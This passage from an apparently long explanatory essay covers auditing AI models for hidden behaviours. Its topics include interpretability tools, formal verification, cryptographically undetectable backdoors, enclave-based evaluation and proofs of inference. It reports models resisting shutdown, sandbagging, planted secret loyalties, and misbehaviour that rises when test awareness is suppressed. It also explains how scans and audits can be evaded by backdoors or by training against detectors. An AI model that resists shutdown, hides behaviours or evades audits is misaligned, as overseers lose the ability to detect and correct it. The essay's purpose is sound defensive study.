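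They also retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by a gentler method. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. *Pando* argues that its models are an easy case, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The result from Wang and colleagues weakens that argument, because a tool may fail on a damaged model and still work on an undamaged one. Damage can also hinder black-box auditors. One of the original *Pando* models had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reason when asked to explain its decision.

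### Pressure on outputs

Auditors with only query access depend entirely on what a model says, and commercial models are trained extensively on what they say. The models in these games have usually had much less of this training, which may make black-box tools look better than they would in a real audit. AuditBench offers some support for this concern. Among its models trained on conversations, the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. In the sandbagging game, where the models' wrong answers closely imitated a weaker model's, reading transcripts failed to identify the sandbagging models, while probes detected one of the two.

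This does not show that white-box tools would outperform black-box tools on commercial models. On AuditBench, white-box tools also did worse after the stronger training, and fell below chat alone. Results also depend on the planted behaviour. Static black-box techniques failed to detect the secret loyalty to a politician in Lamerton and Roger's models unless the auditor knew the politician's name, whereas the flattery in some AuditBench models is visible in normal conversation.

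### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tested whether the gains seen in auditing games carry over to behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers chose three activation-reading tools that had all helped auditors in such games, but none improved predictions of how a model would respond to a changed prompt. They tried hard to get better results, including by having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but found no improvement.

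Unlike an auditing game, the task only required the predicting model to judge whether a proposed cause was real. A tool that doesn't help with that might still help an auditor notice a behaviour that had not appeared in any conversation. But the result means that a tool's success on planted behaviours is not enough to assume it will explain natural ones.

Anthropic reports one case of a white-box tool helping with a natural behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and a natural language autoencoder helped researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers had the weights and the data, and they already knew about the behaviour. The case shows that the tool can contribute to a real investigation, but Anthropic does not report a second team that worked without it, so the case does not show how much the tool helped.

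## Showing that a hidden behaviour is absent

An auditor who wants to report that a model has no backdoor or secret loyalty has to decide when to stop looking for something that may not exist. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers traced a model's switching between languages to its training data, they knew what to look for because they had seen the model do it.

To show that a hidden behaviour is absent, an auditor has to account for every input that might trigger it. A long run of clean answers is evidence only that failures are rare on inputs like the ones tested. Finding a harmless mechanism behind the model's normal answers doesn't rule out a second, harmful one. Somebody may also have hidden the behaviour on purpose.

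An auditor can instead try to prove from the weights that the behaviour is absent for every input in some set. A proof is conclusive, but so far proofs have been feasible only for small networks or narrow claims. Alternatively, the auditor can inspect the model's internals thoroughly enough that a mechanism for the behaviour would have been found. This can be tried on any model, but finding nothing is only weak evidence of absence unless the inspection was likely to find such a mechanism if it existed.

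### A proof for a network with two units

Many networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This network has two such units and takes an input *x* between 0 and 1:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 0.5)

Suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. An auditor with query access might try *x* = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and find that the highest of the 101 answers is 0.5. These answers don't rule out a value above 0.6 somewhere between the tested points. Three more units could add a spike between *x* = 0.301 and *x* = 0.303 that takes *y* above 1.3 without changing any of the 101 answers.

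An auditor with the weights can pass the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the term that subtracts twice that output lies between −1 and 0. Adding the two ranges shows that *y* is between −1 and 1. This proves that *y* never exceeds 1, but it doesn't show whether *y* can exceed 0.6. The limit is loose because the calculation treats the units separately. For *y* to reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

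The auditor can do better by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above it, *y* = *x* − 2(*x* − 0.5) = 1 − *x*, which is also at most 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so the true maximum is 0.5 and the claim holds.

Queries can also contribute to a proof if the auditor can use the weights to limit how fast *y* changes with *x*. Changing *x* by some amount changes the first term by at most that amount and the second by at most twice that amount, so *y* changes by at most three times as much as *x*. Every input lies within 0.005 of one that the auditor has tried, so *y* can't exceed 0.5 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.515. For the network with the spike, the weights allow a slope of about 4,000, so the same calculation would give a limit of about 20, which is too high to be useful.

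### How the number of cases grows

Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and once the auditor knows which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. A network with *n* units has up to 2^*n* on/off combinations. Many never occur. For instance, the second unit in the example is never on while the first is off. But the number that do occur can still grow exponentially with the number of layers.

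In the example network, 2*y* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. If a second copy of the network takes 2*y* as its input, that input covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. The second copy's output therefore rises and falls twice, and has four linear pieces where the first had two. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Fifty copies contain only 100 units but produce about 10^15 pieces.

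Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, avoid listing all the pieces. They quickly calculate a limit for a whole region of inputs, as in the first attempt above, and split the region only if the limit is too loose. This saves a lot of work when most units stay on, or stay off, throughout the region, but it doesn't always help enough. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

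### What verifiers can handle

Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to networks designed to advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units. They proved, for example, that certain networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof rules out this dangerous behaviour for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range. It was possible because the networks had only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

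Verifiers have since handled some image classifiers with over 100 million weights, but only for much smaller sets of inputs. They typically prove that no combination of slight changes to pixel brightness will change the classifier's label for one photograph. An auditor could prove this for 10,000 photographs and still miss a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot.

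Language models are even harder to verify. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so the network can't be split into linear pieces, and the limits a verifier can prove get looser with each layer. Researchers have proved that some small text classifiers keep the same answer when synonyms replace certain words. No verifier can prove a comparable claim about all the prompts a commercial chat model might receive.

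Even a much faster verifier would need a precise claim to prove, and researchers have not agreed on a formal version of "this model never deceives". If the auditor defined deception as writing a false sentence, the verifier would need a formula for whether any given sentence is true. Honest mistakes would also count as deception, while a model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements would pass.

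The auditor could instead require that the model never contradict its own beliefs, as read by a probe. A verifier could work with this requirement, because a linear probe is just another formula. But the theorem would cover only what the probe detects, so the model could still lie if the probe misread its beliefs. Using a second language model to judge the answers has the same weakness, since the theorem would rely on the judge's verdicts even when they were wrong.

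The set of inputs is also hard to define. A novelist may ask for a character who lies, and an agent may deceive people through a series of actions that include no false statement. A formal claim about the agent would have to describe the software and people it deals with. Narrower claims are easier to write down, such as "no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens gives the command that deletes the activity log a probability above one in a million". A proof of that claim would be useful, but the model could still deceive people in many other ways.

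### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove something about a small model is to run it on every input. If a model has to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. An auditor who understands how the model finds the largest number may be able to cover many lists with one argument, for example by proving that its attention always gives more weight to the larger of two numbers by a certain margin.

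In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to establish minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. Proofs therefore offer a way to judge explanations. An explanation that leads to a short proof with a strong guarantee has captured something real about the model, and anyone can check the proof.

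The main obstacle was noise, the many small, patternless effects in the weights that an explanation usually leaves unexplained. These mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst direction. The allowances grow with each step of the calculation, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. This would be a much bigger problem in a model with a hundred layers.

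A guaranteed minimum accuracy also doesn't exclude a hidden behaviour unless the guarantee covers every input. If a proof shows that a model is right on at least 95 per cent of the 16.8 million lists, the model may still be wrong on up to 840,000 of them, and someone could have chosen those as triggers.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, describes its work as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. In much of this work, its researchers no longer require proof. Instead, they try to estimate from a model's weights how often it would show a given behaviour, even one far too rare to find by sampling.

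*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling ordinary inputs would almost never reveal this change in behaviour, but the mechanism that checks the date has to be somewhere in the weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how much an auditor could gain from knowing a model's structure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for about one input in a million. The misbehaviour then has a probability of about 10^−18, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10^18 inputs. An auditor who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply them, which takes about 3 million samples in total.

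This estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the third always holds when the other two do, the true probability is 10^−12, a million times higher than the estimate. A dishonest trainer could deliberately create such a connection. An auditor who relies on this kind of estimate is therefore also claiming to have found every important connection between the parts, which is a version of the original problem.

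ARC has had some success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that takes the distribution of possible inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of values in each layer, without running the network on any particular input. For wide networks with random weights, these estimates are significantly more accurate than sampling. But the method breaks down as networks get deeper, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which introduces a contest to find improvements. The problem is therefore not yet solved even for random networks, which lack the structure that training adds.

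Trained networks are harder still. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights each. For one model with only 432 weights, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate from the weights as accurate as one from random sampling. Sampling is still the best available method for models of this size, and it can't show that a behaviour is absent.

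### Amodei's case for inspection

Most proposals for checking large models rely on inspecting their internals instead. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made an influential case for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if the worry is that a model deceives people, its outward behaviour is the least trustworthy evidence. He compares questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

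Amodei hoped researchers could one day give a model something like a brain scan, with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, which could be before the scan is ready.

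Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet.

Amodei also explained how a developer could make a scan unreliable by training on its results. He compares interpretability to a test set, the questions researchers keep out of training so they can measure what a model has learned. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops reacting, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to represent lies in a way the detector misses. The developer can no longer use that detector to tell which. Adjusting the training process in response to scan results causes the same problem more slowly, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the scan into training. An auditor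 who receives a clean scan should therefore ask whether the developer used the same tool during training, and how often.

Even a good scan would provide only a probability that a model is deceptive. How much a clean result lowers that probability depends on the scan's detection rate, which researchers can so far measure only on models with planted behaviours.

### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internals, also used to believe that interpretability was the way to reach high reliability. By 2025 he thought that neither internal nor external methods were likely to make anyone highly confident that a very advanced model was safe. He also thought that people who dwelt on the flaws of external tests were holding interpretability to a lower standard. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he said that finding deceptive AI even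 "mediumly reliably" would be extremely helpful. He recommended combining several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways.

Several of Nanda's reasons apply to showing that a behaviour is absent. Interpretability tools leave errors, and an auditor doesn't know what those errors contain. Without a ground truth, it is hard to tell how much of a model anyone has understood. Models also seem to have a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits alongside some tidy mechanisms. Nanda guesses that an important ability such as deception would be among the tidy mechanisms, but he can't be sure.

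Nanda gave Wiblin an example of how researchers can mistake suppression for removal. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit looked thorough, since the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit had probably overridden the old fact with a much stronger one, without erasing it. He thinks many methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge do the same. This matters most if a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because undoing the suppression is much easier than teaching the model the knowledge again.

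Simple external methods were also enough for Nanda's team to answer a question about motives. Some models had interfered with attempts to shut them down, possibly because of a drive to survive. The team read the models' chains of thought, and the models seemed confused about their instructions, because shutting down would have prevented them from finishing their task. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, the resistance fell to zero. This is good evidence that a survival drive did not cause the behaviour in those tests. It doesn't rule out such a drive in other situations, but a scan with a moderate detection rate wouldn't have ruled it out either.

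### What understanding 99.9 per cent of a model would buy

In the interview, Wiblin asked whether deception could be hidden in the 10 per cent, or even the 1 per cent, of a model that nobody understands. Some researchers answer that if an auditor really understood 99.9 per cent of a model, the developer could build a version containing only the understood part and use that instead. Any deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1 per cent would be gone, so the auditor would no longer need to show that the original model lacked it.

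The answer works in principle, but the 0.1 per cent could be important. In a model with 100 billion weights, it would be 100 million weights, nearly as many as in the smallest version of GPT-2, a complete language model. A check for a passcode would need far fewer. Leaving out the 0.1 per cent might remove abilities that customers pay for, and the developer would then have a reason to put it back.

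It is also unclear whether the percentage measures the share of weights that somebody has explained, the share of variation in the activations that an explanation reproduces, or the share of the model's performance that survives when the explanation replaces the original. A sparse autoencoder might reproduce nearly all the variation and still pass on information that nobody has interpreted, because the exact strength of each feature can carry more information than the feature's name describes. The simplified model would then also contain the hidden behaviour, in the part that people believed they understood.

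The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a stricter standard in *AlgZoo*. It counts a model as fully understood when an estimate based on the model's mechanism leaves no more bits of surprise than the bits of selection that went into choosing the model during training. Vague names can't hide gaps in an explanation, because whatever the explanation fails to predict counts against it. But ARC considers this standard harder to meet than matching the accuracy of sampling, and it has not yet matched sampling for the model with 432 weights.

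A sceptical estimate from 2025 was that existing explanations accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they tried to explain. Even if explanations accounted for 99.9 per cent, the understood part could consist of millions of small rules, each harmless, and an auditor would still have to work out what they do in combination. So the proposal to run only the understood part gives researchers a goal, but auditors can't use it yet.

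### Both positions at the end of 2026

Nanda's team acted on his doubts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead choose practical tasks on which it could measure progress. The team couldn't rule out that others would succeed with enough time, but near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and later concluded that these measures had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

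The team's main example of the practical approach is a test result that wrongly suggested misbehaviour was absent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not need to understand the whole model to show that the original result was unreliable. But the steering corrected only partly for this awareness, so an auditor cannot infer from the 8 per cent figure how often the model would misbehave if it did not suspect a test.

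Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. The team still does basic research on how models think, at several levels of detail.

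The two teams' approaches have therefore become more similar in practice. Amodei's bet could still prove right, since he gave it five to ten years from 2025, but Anthropic's researchers now work mostly on more modest goals than a scan that finds almost everything. The external methods that Nanda wanted to include have also become weaker. In 2025 he called it extraordinarily convenient that models reasoned in readable English, but warned that this was fragile. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors now need to inspect models' internals more than before, whether or not inspection has become reliable enough.

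Some researchers are still pursuing the more ambitious goal. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its plan to detect misalignment through mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are tangled. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata's explanation is that the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review). He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of this type of model, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its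 last layer were easy to interpret. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata's and Hilton's estimates probably measure different things, because someone can name most of a model's neurons without knowing what the billions of connections between them do in an unfamiliar situation. If Cammarata is right, inspection will be faster and need fewer intermediate tools, each of which has its own errors. An auditor would still have to show that no combination of the named neurons produces the hidden behaviour.

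### Backdoors that an auditor could not find

Both routes depend on the assumption that someone with the weights and enough skill could in principle find the behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that this assumption is false in practice for certain networks in which the trainer has planted a backdoor and kept a secret key for using it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

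Their results depend on the auditor's access:

- **With queries alone**, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This holds for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
- **With the weights and the training data**, no efficient auditor can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. This holds for two kinds of simple network that rely on random features, one of them with a single hidden layer, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe.

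Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deep networks that take whole numbers as input, begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and have later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoored and honest weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess which kind of network they had. If the distributions differ by 1 per cent in total variation distance, the best possible detector is right 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The backdoor's key lets its owner find very different inputs that get almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues need standard cryptographic assumptions only to prove that nobody without the key can do this.

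These theorems also limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method produced networks that were robust to small changes in their inputs, and a trainer could add an undetectable backdoor to them. A verifier that never wrongly certifies a network as robust could not certify the backdoored ones. If it also ran in a reasonable time, it could certify almost none of the networks without backdoors, because otherwise its results would reveal which networks had backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore regard undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

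Neither white-box theorem covers commercial language models. These have attention layers, for instance, and developers normally train the first layer instead of leaving it random. Bogdanov and colleagues mention that other researchers have extended such results to a class of language models, but this requires much heavier cryptography and is far from practical. In that work, even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. The theorems are still a reason not to claim that full access to the weights is always enough to find a backdoor.

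### Dishonest trainers, accidents and training records

The theorems are about someone who deliberately chooses a secret key and designs the network around it, so they matter when an auditor doesn't trust the trainer or someone who could have tampered with the training. When a model learns to flatter its users because people rewarded flattery, nobody has chosen a key, and ordinary training doesn't reward the model for making the flattery cryptographically hard to find. The flattery may still be hard to find for other reasons, such as its rarity or the size of the model, but these theorems provide no evidence that it must be.

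An auditor can't always tell from the weights whether a network has a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that honestly trained networks of the kind they study also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. These pairs do no harm in an honest network because no efficient method can find them, but the trainer of a backdoored network knows how to produce them. Since the two networks can look the same and differ only in what the trainer knows, an auditor has to investigate how the trainer made the network.

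Training records can provide some of this information, but they have to be unusually complete. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and changes only the random numbers used in training, replacing them with others that also look random. An auditor who checked the data and repeated every training step with the trainer's random numbers would get an identical network and notice nothing wrong.

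The auditor therefore also has to control or verify where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply them, the trainer could prove they were drawn properly, or several independent servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. These steps all have to happen before or during training, so an auditor who arrives afterward can't fix the problem by asking for a copy of the numbers.

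An auditor can also try to disable a possible backdoor without first finding it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger that depends on a small, precise change. But this requires knowing roughly how large the change would be, and a trainer who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that survives it. A little further training is also unreliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors persist through it. If such a defence works, the auditor can report that the protected system resists a certain kind of trigger, but not that the model has no backdoor.

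Records can help an auditor investigate traits that arise by accident. The auditor can read the training examples, see which answers earned rewards and compare earlier versions of the model to find out when a habit appeared. The data can also reveal cruder forms of tampering. For example, a language model picked out some of the conversations that Lamerton and Roger had used to plant the secret loyalty in their model. But clean data doesn't prove that a model learned nothing unwanted from it.

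Goldwasser and colleagues also note that verifying the training process works best when the customer specifies the method and the outside company supplies only computing power. It is much harder when the company also supplies the expertise, because the auditor then has to judge whether the company chose the method honestly. The developer of a commercial language model chooses the method, the data and the random numbers, so an auditor who confirms from a record that the developer followed its own plan must still examine the plan.

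## Checking a model whose weights the auditor may not see

Developers of commercial models rarely give outside auditors a copy of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train and that stolen weights could threaten national security. An auditor who wants to use probes or steering on such a model needs a way to study its internals without being able to copy the weights.

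The auditor also needs evidence that the public is using the model they audited. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may have a commercial reason to swap versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. An auditor could study every activation of a model without learning whether customers use it. Proof of which model wrote an answer is not enough either, since that model may never have been audited.

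### Studying internals without copying them

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google helped fund, lists seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the audit ends.

Activations can reveal a model's weights. Suppose one step in a model multiplies a list of 4,000 numbers by a table of 16 million weights. An auditor who can record the step's input and output for 4,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve a set of linear equations for all 16 million weights. Giving an auditor unlimited access to activations could therefore be almost as risky as giving them the weights.

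The simplest way to protect the weights is to have the auditor work in a secure room at the developer's site, on the developer's machines, and take away only what the developer has checked. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but consider it unfeasible at present. This arrangement also protects only the developer, who can watch every test, while the auditor can't be sure which model is on the machine.

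An auditor can avoid an on-site visit by using a remote interface. The auditor sends a request, and the developer's servers return only the measurements that the two sides have agreed on. One existing tool for this, *vLLM-Lens* from the UK AI Security Institute, completed a test evaluation in under six minutes on each of five models, the largest of which has a trillion weights. It works only with the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, so it can't measure everything an auditor might want. The auditor still has to trust the developer to run each request honestly.

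Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can share one:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
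3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its hash. The chip signs the complete set of hashes.
4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, each party sends its data to the enclave through an encrypted connection.

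A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash. If the software is sound, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data or fake the computation.

### One request through an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a complete system of this kind, combining an enclave, a standard interface for measurements, and a controlled exit that limits what leaves. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a closely matching design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The interface in that design would let auditors record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and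 see which of the model's specialised parts process each token.

Suppose an auditor wants to run a deception probe on 1,000 conversations in which the model denies having a hidden goal. In a system like this, the request might work as follows:

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| In, from the developer | The weights and the code that runs the model, both encrypted |
| In, from the auditor | The conversations, the probe, and the layer and token to read, all encrypted |
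| Inside the enclave | The model processes each conversation, and the probe turns one activation into a score |
| Out, to the auditor | 1,000 scores, once the exit control has checked them against the agreed limits |
| Never leaves | The weights, the full activations and the conversations |

The scores take up 4 kilobytes at four bytes each. A model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the scores could not contain a meaningful share of it. But a size limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers. The limit also has to apply to the whole audit, because many small requests add up.

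Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer, the software in the enclave and the rules for what may leave it. The auditor also has to trust that the developer loaded the right weights. The enclave can publish a hash of the weights it received, but someone still has to show that the product on sale uses those same weights.

According to the ICML paper, confidential computing is ready for production, but the paper's measurement interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain has tested part of such a system by running *vLLM-Lens* in an enclave on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The enclave's protections slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent with *vLLM-Lens* running, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, explain that a GPU normally replays a recorded series of operations. The measuring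 tool can't work during a replay, so the computer has to send each operation to the GPU separately, and encryption slows this traffic.

The tool itself adds more time than the encryption. In one reported set-up, a job that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. Auditors could probably accept a fivefold slowdown for a few thousand conversations.

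### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

Auditors also have reasons to keep their tests secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the test could train its model to underperform on the tested tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Test questions can also leak into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Tests on subjects such as weapons may also contain dangerous information.

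An auditor who uses a developer's ordinary online service sends it every question in readable form. The developer can promise in a contract not to keep the questions, but the auditor cannot check that it keeps this promise. Bucknall and colleagues report that, for this reason, the owners of a well-known reasoning test held back its fully private questions from OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version.

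The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation ran in under two hours, but the model was GPT-2 and the biology questions were public, so neither side had secrets to protect.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial in which both the developer and the auditors had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set of questions.

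Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. In the trial, however, Google's software used too many proprietary functions for this to be practical. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code.

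The evaluators were trying to keep their questions from Google, but they still had to trust it to some extent, because Google also ran the cloud service and its systems signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. They received the model's answers but no activations, so this tested secrecy rather than deeper access. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still processes them and may recognise that it is being tested.

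Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing costs did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### Comparing the service with the audited model

After the audit, the auditor can check the public service by asking it the same questions and comparing its answers with those from the enclave session. The auditor doesn't need the weights to do this.

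Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time, while a cheaper substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 200 answers to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of a miss. If the substitute says "yes" 59 per cent of the time, the difference is one-tenth as large and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers, or 20,000.

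Comparing a service's answers with those the audited model gave earlier can reveal a crude substitution, but a match doesn't prove that the weights are the same. The substitute might differ only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. A dishonest service could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the audited model. Even an honest service may not reproduce the earlier answers exactly, because rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests are processed together.

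A check on the computation itself can be stricter. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the audit runs in a hardware enclave, which publishes signed results in a public registry. Users can then verify that they are dealing with the audited model, though this again relies on the hardware.

### Commitments and proofs

A developer can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of them. The usual method, a Merkle tree, splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. The developer can't later change any weight without changing this final hash. To show that one block out of a billion belongs to the committed model, the developer needs to reveal only that block and about 30 hashes.

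A commitment fixes which model the developer is talking about, but the service could still run another one. To rule this out for a particular answer, the developer has to prove that the committed weights produced it.

Such a proof is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. To check a claim that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*, a checker can choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If each table is 4,000 by 4,000, this takes about 48 million multiplications, while computing *C* from scratch in the standard way takes 64 billion. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of about 2 billion, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in 2 billion chance of passing.

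*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies a related technique to a language model's entire calculation, and the person checking the proof needs only the commitment, not the weights. Under standard assumptions about the hash function, an attempt to cheat has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of succeeding.

A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. The table also includes zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, and the faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which checks the calculation along selected paths through the network.

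| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds | 3.4 MB | No, it reveals those on the path |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 1 second per 111 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

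The times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random draws and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token after a given text. Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model in the table, but it uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token.

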